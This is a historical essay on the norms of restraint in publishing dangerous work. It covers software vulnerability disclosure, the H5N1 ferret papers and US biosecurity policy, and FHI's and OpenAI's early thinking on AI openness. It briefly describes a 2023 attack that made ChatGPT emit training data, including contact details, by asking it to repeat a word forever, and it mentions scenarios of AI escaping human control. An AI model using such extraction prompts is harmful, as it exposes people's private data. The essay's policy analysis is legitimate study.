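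In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details whether or not a patch was ready. In January 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to patch it. Microsoft had asked it to wait, and protested that holding to the deadline put customers at risk. The following month Project Zero kept the 90-day deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch nearly ready.

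If a vendor had received a report on 1 March and never produced a patch, the report would have become public at very different times under these policies.

| Policy | Limit on silence | Earliest publication without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 2000 | 45 days, with exceptions | 15 April |
| Christey and Wysopal, 2002 | 30 days, longer if the vendor acts in good faith | 31 March |
| Google, 2010 | 60 days for critical flaws | 30 April |
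| Microsoft, 2010 | None stated, unless attacks begin | No fixed date |
| Project Zero, 2014 | 90 days | 30 May |

From 2021, if a vendor produced a patch within the 90 days, Project Zero normally waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the patch. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within a week of each report, the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. These notices let customers know that a patch should be coming while revealing very little to attackers.

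The European Union has turned part of the custom into law. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makers of products with digital elements must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, starting on 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and, as a rule, publish information about the flaws they have fixed.

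Urgent reporting has the same trigger that Microsoft chose in 2010, but governments now hear about the flaw before the public does. While the law was in draft, security experts objected that officials would collect unpatched vulnerabilities, which intelligence agencies might use or thieves might steal. The duty to report falls on manufacturers, so an independent researcher who finds a flaw can still choose when to publish.

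### Does disclosure speed up patching?

Deadlines make sense only if vendors respond to publicity, contrary to Spafford's view. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq. The study compared when each flaw became public with when the vendor released a patch. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

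If a flaw had the same chance of being patched each day and the average wait was 50 days, multiplying that chance by 2.5 would cut the average wait to 20 days. Vendors do not actually patch at a steady rate, so this example gives only a rough sense of the size of the effect. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source vendors.

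Finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish early, so some of the effect could come from differences between the flaws. For instance, a finder might go public after hearing that a patch was close. Still, an effect this large would be hard to explain by selection alone, and the result is the best answer to Spafford's doubts. It does not address Culp's worry about customers, because releasing a patch sooner does little for someone who leaves it uninstalled for a year.

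### Flaws in AI systems

The AI field can borrow from this history in two separate ways. The simpler is to report flaws in AI systems much as researchers report them in other software. In 2023, for example, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

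Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI still lacks much of what makes vulnerability reporting routine in software. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a way to send one report to several developers, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Patches may also be less reliable than in software, since a model trained to refuse one wording of a dangerous request may still answer another. The custom of disclosure still fits AI fairly well, because there is a vendor to tell and something for it to repair. But it has little to do with release restraint, because the model is usually in public use already.

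### A model treated as an exploit

The other borrowing is to treat a capable model as if it were itself an exploit, which its developer should withhold while the world prepares. OpenAI took this approach in 2019 when it called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Microsoft had abandoned that term nine years earlier, but many security researchers still used it, so the wording is weak evidence of who suggested it.

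A model that writes convincing fake news has no obvious equivalent of a software vendor. Social networks could look for machine-written posts, newspapers could check their sources and readers could become more suspicious, but none of them created the weakness or can remove it alone. To follow the security custom, a developer would at least have to name the people it was warning and give them something they could use.

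The patch is just as hard to identify. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written at FHI by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, discusses criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. No update can remove that habit, and most people would want to keep it because it is useful. A bank could require a second check before sending money, but every other organisation would have to adopt its own.

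When there is no patch to wait for, a developer has no clear point at which to end a delay. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped build a copy of GPT-2 as a student, pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, far less than OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. A month is often long enough to fix a program, but nobody knows how long a society needs to get used to fake text.

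AI release also differs from vulnerability disclosure in who can end the secrecy. A software vendor wants a flaw kept quiet, but the person who found it can publish it, so the vendor keeps its promises. An AI developer that withholds its own model is both the finder and the owner of the dangerous thing. If it waits too long, no outside researcher can publish the model in protest unless someone leaks it or builds another. The developer is therefore more like a vendor than like Rain Forest Puppy, and only fear of embarrassment holds it to any deadline it announces.

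### How far publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, which they call the offense-defense balance of knowledge. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply a discovery but not make it themselves. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the danger and a remedy exists that can reach everyone who needs it.

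Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it online, and because flaws are plentiful, an attacker may well find the same one independently. Some other fields do badly. In the paper's example from nuclear engineering, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter. Some viruses are also very hard to vaccinate against, so learning how to make one may do little to help doctors.

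In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He was following his field's habit of publishing flaws, but the habit suited locks badly because nobody could send them a patch, as they could with software. The only complete remedy was for building owners to replace the whole system of locks by hand, one building at a time. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

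Shevlane and Dafoe think many uses of AI resemble the locks. AI imitates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit social arrangements that are hard to change. Detection is of limited help. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, found that once its detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch. Detecting faked voices might require monitoring private calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software.

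Grover's creators and other developers who published their models disagreed, arguing that competent attackers would build their own models regardless, so secrecy mainly deprived defenders of something to study. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that a government may be able to reproduce a published result, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. They add that the defender is often a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could probably make the discovery itself. This argument is weaker when the defender is a local newspaper or a small online shop, which must wait for someone else to build a detector.

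A better reply is that the comparison understates how hard it is to get software patched. According to Culp, the worms of 2001 got through because customers had ignored patches for months. If publication can serve security even when users are that slow, the slow pace of social change is a weaker argument for secrecy in AI. The paper also accepts that the balance varies within AI. Vendors can patch the flaws that a model finds in software, so giving defenders access to the model first would closely follow the security custom. The reply is least convincing for cloned voices and mass-produced lies, because even attentive users have no patch to install against them.

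Shevlane and Dafoe were working at FHI when they reported that AI researchers had taken their concepts from computer security, and they thought the borrowing had gone too far. Their account of where the language came from is credible because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival field's influence. Their criticism is also evidence against the idea that FHI simply passed the security custom on to AI developers, although their paper appeared in 2020, after OpenAI had finished its staged release.

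## The H5N1 bird flu experiments and the rules on dual-use research

Biologists have also had to handle dangers that no patch can fix. In 2011 two laboratories reported H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals virologists use to judge how flu might spread among people. By then H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, mostly from poultry. The US government asked two journals to leave out the details, then dropped the request after four months. Since then it has controlled such work mainly by deciding what to fund.

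### From Asilomar to an advisory board

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a successor that would cover all biohazards.

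Asilomar dealt with accidents. Its organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the participants did not set out to keep results secret. Publication became a bigger worry after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001, killing five people. In 2004 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment, including making a pathogen more transmissible, that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them.

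The Fink report also proposed a standing panel of experts, which the government created that year as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board could advise but could not stop an experiment or a paper. In 2005 it considered a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and supported its publication.

### Two papers, reviewed twice

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his ferret paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent his to Nature. NIH had funded both projects, and in October 2011 the government asked the NSABB to review the manuscripts. The board advised the journals to print the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication". The health department passed this advice on in December as a non-binding recommendation. NSABB members called the recommendation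 a first, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

In a statement accompanying the request, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012), officials said the government was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. *Science*'s editor made his cooperation depend on such a plan.

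Some virologists objected to restricting the research to a list of approved readers. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer (2011) published an argument by Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem. Such a list would probably leave those scientists out.

On 30 December 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the new research could undermine a framework its members had agreed earlier that year, under which countries share flu samples and get better access to vaccines in return. The risk was real, because Indonesia had already stopped sharing H5N1 samples in 2007 in a dispute over who benefited from them.

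On 20 January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. The pause lasted a year. In February WHO convened a small group in Geneva, mostly flu scientists and health officials, which favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the government asked the NSABB to review them again.

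NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports the results of that second review, held on 29 and 30 March. The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications, but asked him not to add anything that would let a reader make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

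### What divided the board

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were. The majority concluded that they did not appear to combine high lethality with airborne spread. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that his revised paper made clear the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. The six dissenters thought the altered viruses still looked as dangerous as the natural strain they came from, which was known to be highly pathogenic in people, and that someone could misuse the paper in the near future.

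They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that knowing which mutations mattered would help health officials recognise threatening strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The dissenters replied that natural viruses might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. The dissenters had the better argument about near-term benefits, because knowing the mutations is of little use if surveillance can't find them in time. But the majority was also considering the harm secrecy could do, including if other countries thought the United States was withholding information that could protect them.

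Since December, board members had seen new data, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing, so it is hard to say what changed the board's mind. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. Michael Osterholm, a dissenter who directs the Minnesota centre, complained to NIH that it had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the result. Neither man was neutral, since Kawaoka had a paper to publish and Osterholm had just been outvoted.

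### Why cutting the details failed

Cutting the details made sense only if the people responsible for public health could still get them. These people worked in government laboratories, hospitals and veterinary services across the countries where H5N1 was circulating. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, send them the material and stop them from passing it on. No institution had the legal authority to do this in all those countries.

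American law made it harder to share the details only with scientists who needed them. If NIH held the details as unclassified files, journalists and others could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Classifying them would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who needed them. US export controls generally exempt openly published research, but a passage removed from a paper could lose that exemption, and sending it to a health laboratory abroad might then require a licence.

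The Dutch government applied its export rules to publication and told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his revised manuscript to Science. He called this censorship, applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

By the end of March the US government still had no mechanism for restricted sharing, though both sides of the NSABB agreed that it badly needed one. The board's December compromise had depended on such a mechanism. Without it, the methods could in practice only be published for everyone or withheld from everyone. Some members may therefore have voted to publish because they thought withholding the methods had become the worse option, even if they didn't think the papers had become safe.

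In biology's best-known attempt to restrict information, the procedure for giving dangerous details only to approved readers never came into operation. This is an important qualification to the field's reputation for knowing how to impose such restrictions.

### From manuscripts to funding

The NSABB thought it had been brought in too late. In its March findings, it argued that scientists and officials should identify dual-use problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready. The National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013) dates the first federal policy on such research to 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. Later policies moved further toward identifying these problems early.

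| Date | Measure | Where control falls |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Agencies review the projects they fund, looking for seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins |
| September 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | Universities set up their own review bodies |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government withholds new money from certain work on flu, SARS and MERS |
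| 2017 | Review framework | A health department panel examines the riskiest proposals before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One system replaces the earlier policies and covers more pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive order | The White House suspends federal funding for work it considers dangerous |
| July 2026 | New federal policy | The government bans funding for seven kinds of research and sends borderline proposals to an independent board |

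The 2014 pause covered gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. It followed a summer of accidents in government laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers on the NIH campus had found forgotten vials of smallpox.

The accidents shifted people's fears from malicious readers, the main worry in 2011, to viruses escaping from labs. An editor could hinder a malicious reader by deleting a paragraph, but could not stop a virus from escaping before the research was written up. Control over funding addresses both dangers because it can prevent the experiment. It is also easier for a government to impose. A US agency can attach conditions to a grant with little difficulty, but it risks a constitutional fight if it tries to censor a paper.

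Officials still had to estimate how likely an accident was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby used general records of laboratory infections to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that the particular safeguards at his laboratory in Rotterdam made the risk negligible. There had been too few serious accidents for either side to prove that its approach was right.

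### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The combined policy of 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year. It is dated 20 July and is the first policy to ban federal funding for this work outright.

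The ban covers seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct one. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and notes that most of the seven categories appeared in the Fink report of 2004. He says the ban rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Scientists whose work might stray into a banned category must submit a risk assessment to the new independent board before they can receive funding. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

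The ban applies only if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", which reviewers must, under a footnote, weigh against the benefits for vaccines and treatments. To decide whether an experiment is banned, they therefore have to work through much of the argument that divided the NSABB in 2012. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for the banned category.

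People who disagree about gain-of-function research share this complaint. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent illness.

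Forty projects that officials had halted in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so the suspension covers far more than the pandemic viruses that prompted it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agencies have set up the review board and issued guidance. The deadlines, counted from 20 July, are 18 October for the board and 17 November for the guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies.

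Journals are still almost free to decide what to publish. Under the 2026 policy, editors "could consider" giving risky manuscripts a stricter review. A funder can still affect publication by requiring a scientist to manage sensitive information, for instance by warning a journal before submitting a paper. But the funder sets that condition when it awards the grant, before there is a paper to redact.

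The largest gap in the rules is privately funded research. Institutions that take no federal funds are only encouraged to follow the rules, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would need new legislation.

### FHI's own work on biology

FHI's researchers used the H5N1 dispute as a case study for their own proposals. During the 2014 funding pause, the government commissioned a study that quantified the risks of gain-of-function research but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie addressed this problem by proposing to estimate only the risk and add it to the project's cost, for example by making laboratories buy liability insurance.

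Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a grant of $500,000 a year would have a full cost of $10.5 million, and the funder could ask whether the science was worth that much. If the chance were one in 10 million, the added cost would be only $100,000. Because the result depends so heavily on the probability, the method can't settle a dispute like the one between Lipsitch and Fouchier, but it does make an insurer risk its own money on an estimate.

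*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Lewis and colleagues (2019), deals more directly with the problem of release. Gronvall was a co-author, along with Sandberg and others from FHI. The paper examined H5N1 and two other disputed discoveries, and recommended that scientists try to foresee dangerous results before starting work. It also advised them to compare how much a piece of information would help well-meaning people with how much it would help malicious ones, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the malicious.

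In 2012 the NSABB had already called for earlier review, so FHI did not originate that idea. The comparison between well-meaning and malicious users resembles the question Shevlane and Dafoe asked about AI a year later at the same institute. They could easily have taken it from their colleagues, though computer security researchers had been weighing attackers against defenders since the 1990s.

Biology was also part of FHI's thinking before either paper. Bostrom used the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example when he introduced the idea of information hazards. The paper on the unilateralist's curse opens with scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and disagree about publishing it. FHI and biology are therefore not fully independent explanations of release restraint. If a developer withheld a model after reading Bostrom, biology would have influenced it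 indirectly, so evidence for one explanation should not be treated as evidence against the other.

Influence may also have run the other way. The 2026 policy includes "an information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous, so FHI's vocabulary had reached the rules for biology as well as the debate about AI. The term was so common by then that its use does not show that any official had read Bostrom.

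### Routes into AI that bypass FHI

AI researchers knew of biology's example independently of FHI. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main American association for AI research, convened a panel on the field's long-term future. He deliberately held its meeting at Asilomar to recall the biologists' meeting there in 1975. The panel was sceptical of predictions that machines would soon surpass people, so it was not simply repeating Bostrom's ideas. The choice of venue shows that senior computer scientists already saw the biologists' meeting as a model for scientific responsibility, but the panel did not lead developers to withhold their work.

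Science and Nature, which many AI researchers read, covered the H5N1 dispute for months, as did newspapers. Some people in AI had also trained in biology. Dario Amodei, who was research director at OpenAI when it released GPT-2, had a doctorate in biophysics and had worked at Stanford's medical school. His background is weak evidence of influence at best, since a biophysicist can finish a doctorate without thinking much about dual-use policy.

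There is better evidence that the comparison with biology could have reached AI developers through other writers on technology policy. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research*, by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and the technologist Aviv Ovadya, compared the two fields directly, and neither writer was on FHI's staff. But the 2018 report on malicious use had already pointed AI researchers to the gain-of-function debate, so the paper can't show that the comparison would have reached developers as early without FHI.

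Former FHI staff also appear on some of the routes that seem to bypass it. RAND's centre on AI and security produced its framework for high-risk biology, which makes RAND an obvious place for ideas to pass between the two fields. Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, had earlier worked at FHI. Farquhar later joined Google DeepMind as a researcher. These careers don't prove that anyone used biology to justify withholding a model, but they make it harder to find a route with no FHI connection.

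The kind of restraint a developer adopts may be better evidence of where that restraint came from than its staff's careers. A developer that trains a model and then decides how much to publish is doing roughly what the NSABB tried in 2011. By the time OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, the focus of American biosecurity policy had shifted mostly to earlier stages of research. A developer copying current practice in biology would assess the danger before training the model and be prepared not to train it.

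AI developers can let people use a model through an API without releasing the model itself. The NSABB had no equivalent option, since a health laboratory can't use a set of mutations without seeing what they are. But American officials eventually chose to control the biology research through its funding, which works only when the government pays for the work. The companies that build the largest AI models raise their own money, so no public funder can stop a project by refusing a grant.

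## OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute before GPT-2, 2015–2018

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work. Its co-founder Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Three weeks after the launch, the founders privately agreed to eventually share less. Their emails, which became public through a legal fight between them, are the best evidence on whether FHI's ideas reached OpenAI before it first restricted a model.

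### The email of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to three other founders, Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the organisation's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

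OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it for abandoning its founding mission. The main text of its post quotes Sutskever only up to a parenthesis in which he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

An email to Musk from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had prompted the discussion. Early releases blacked out the sender's name, but *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints correspondence from public records, identifies him as Hassabis. He told Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to a blog post that gave some of the reasons. Hassabis had a commercial interest in the argument, since DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for the same researchers and openness was one of OpenAI's attractions.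 But Sutskever was writing to his own colleagues and had no need to humour Hassabis.

The post was *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander had published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander imagines two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and he will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his progress, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch the machine on, so openness lets the least careful developer decide how soon the AI is used.

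Alexander accepts that openness also has the benefit of stopping one company from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. He thinks this matters most if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. In a "hard takeoff", a system might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond that of any human within a month, leaving people little time to use their own AIs to keep the others in check.

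Alexander credits Bostrom, calling his own approach "more Bostromian" and sending readers to *Superintelligence* for the full argument. He is dismayed that people who have read Bostrom are backing OpenAI. Some of Bostrom's ideas were older. The British statistician I. J. Good, after whom Alexander named his careful developer, had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. American writers on AI risk such as Eliezer Yudkowsky commonly used the phrase "hard takeoff", while Bostrom's book discusses a "fast" takeoff.

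Sutskever kept Alexander's phrase when he summarised the essay. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He changed the argument by replacing Alexander's careless Dr. Amoral with someone "unscrupulous", which suggests a person closer to a deliberate wrongdoer. Alexander also objected to open-sourcing AI from the start, whereas Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open later.

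This is strong evidence that Bostrom's argument reached OpenAI. It passed from his book to a blogger, then to a rival executive, and then to OpenAI's head of research, who restated it in private and drew a conclusion about publishing. FHI's only part in this was employing Bostrom. The evidence that the argument changed anyone's mind is weaker. Sutskever replied 48 minutes after Musk forwarded Hassabis's message, which isn't long to read a lengthy essay and rethink a publication policy. He may have read the essay in December, or already held the same view.

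### A veto planned before the essay

The founders had been discussing limits on release for six months by then. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of their correspondence, Altman first proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015, as a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he wrote that he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied that he agreed with the whole plan.

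Altman became more specific that autumn. According to Field's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he suggested in October that he and Musk be the first members of a safety board, which would be the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board of directors to approve any release of technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected to other parts of the plan but not to this rule.

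Alexander published his essay four weeks later, so it can't have given the founders the idea of holding dangerous work back. Bostrom could have, since *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, in the same message in which he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Altman admired it too. But the vocabulary in Altman's emails is not Bostrom's. The Manhattan Project and the second key both suggest nuclear weapons, a comparison many people had made without reading any philosophy, and requiring a board to approve important decisions is ordinary corporate governance.

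In public the founders promised more openness than they intended. Altman's statement to Levy did not allow for a veto, although he had proposed one weeks earlier. Sutskever's remark about recruitment suggests that they wanted to attract researchers, who built their careers on publication and whom OpenAI expected to pay less than its competitors did. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that the launch announcement mainly had to appeal to the research community, or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire.

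Openness therefore had a self-interested motive as well as an idealistic one, and the founders could expect the self-interested motive to weaken once they had hired the people they needed. This fits the corporate account of release restraint. But Sutskever's stated reason for becoming less open later was danger rather than money, and he gave it in a private message to people who would not have been shocked by a commercial reason.

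By March 2016 the founders had a version of this position for outsiders. A fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this seemed best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the wording. OpenAI's worry about dangerous releases therefore predates GPT-2, though the company could still have used it in 2019 to excuse how it handled the model.

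Sutskever's reply, Altman's June and November proposals, and Brockman's draft never mention Bostrom or FHI. One would expect this if Bostrom's ideas had arrived second-hand, but also if they had made no difference.

### What the lawsuit settled

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports his testimony that he came up with the name OpenAI and that "open" stood for "open source". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's "Yup" is hard to reconcile with his testimony ten years later. The email deserves more weight because he wrote it before he was suing OpenAI or running a competing AI company.

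Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer ended by accusing OpenAI's leaders of failing to open-source their technology or put safety first. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the court never decided what the founders had promised.

The trial was also a poor source on why OpenAI had begun to withhold its models. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Musk talked about those risks anyway, but neither side needed to establish where OpenAI's caution about publishing came from.

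The exhibits do contain two other reasons for secrecy. In July 2017 Musk warned Sutskever and Brockman that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and suggested this might be a reason to change course. Brockman agreed. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla the previous year, made the commercial argument to Musk that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might make things worse by publishing, because Google could easily copy its advances and use them on a much larger scale.

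Karpathy's argument has the same structure as Alexander's, with Google in place of Dr. Amoral. In both, a laboratory that publishes its research gives an advantage to whoever can exploit it fastest. An OpenAI founder could therefore have wanted to publish less in 2018 out of concern for humanity's survival, OpenAI's survival or both.

### Bostrom on information and openness

Bostrom wrote about dangerous knowledge in general before he considered what AI laboratories should publish. Most of his paper "Information Hazards" (2011) sorts the dangers into types. A data hazard is specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which can help an enemy who has no blueprint. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a danger that is already public, because an enemy choosing among many possible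 weapons benefits from knowing which ones experts fear.

A language model's weights can be a data hazard, and the news that such a model works can be an idea hazard. A developer that keeps the weights private but announces that they are too dangerous to release reduces the data hazard but creates an attention hazard.

The paper gives names to categories of harm, including trivial ones such as spoiling the end of a film, but it doesn't provide a policy for handling them. An OpenAI employee who had read it would have had a term for the problem, but no guidance on how long to delay a model's release or whom to consult.

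*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) is much closer to the question OpenAI faced. Bostrom separately considers several kinds of openness, including about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. In the long term, he thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably good too, but openness about source code and science could make the race to build advanced AI so close that the winner has no time to be careful.

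Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading laboratory is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs 8 months to test its system. If it works in secret, it can finish the tests and still be first by 4 months. If it publishes its code and its lead falls to 3 months, it must either skip most of the tests or let the rival overtake it. Publishing its testing methods would shorten its lead much less, and would make the rival's system safer if the rival finished first.

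Bostrom also gives the main argument for openness, which is that a tighter race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. He notes that preventing such a monopoly was one of OpenAI's stated motives for being open.

The argument for secrecy works only if the careful laboratory has a lead to protect. When OpenAI was founded, Musk told its staff that their competitors outgunned them by a ridiculous margin. This may be why Sutskever could accept Alexander's reasoning and still think sharing everything was right for the moment.

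Bostrom's paper came out after the January email, so it can't explain the email. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) linked to the paper on 4 May. In August, Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) listed OpenAI's launch, Alexander's essay, a reply to that essay, and Bostrom's paper as the main contributions to the past year's debate. So Bostrom's book helped start the argument, but his paper on openness was partly a response to OpenAI.

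Krakovna was writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity that works on AI risk. FLI had also reposted Alexander's essay with its original publication date. Both FLI and FHI were therefore spreading Bostrom's ideas, and anyone at OpenAI who followed the subject could have come across them without any contact with Oxford.

### The Oxford workshop of February 2017

FHI dealt directly with OpenAI's staff in 2017. On 19 and 20 February it held a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" with two Cambridge research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the programme and names 36 participants in an appendix.

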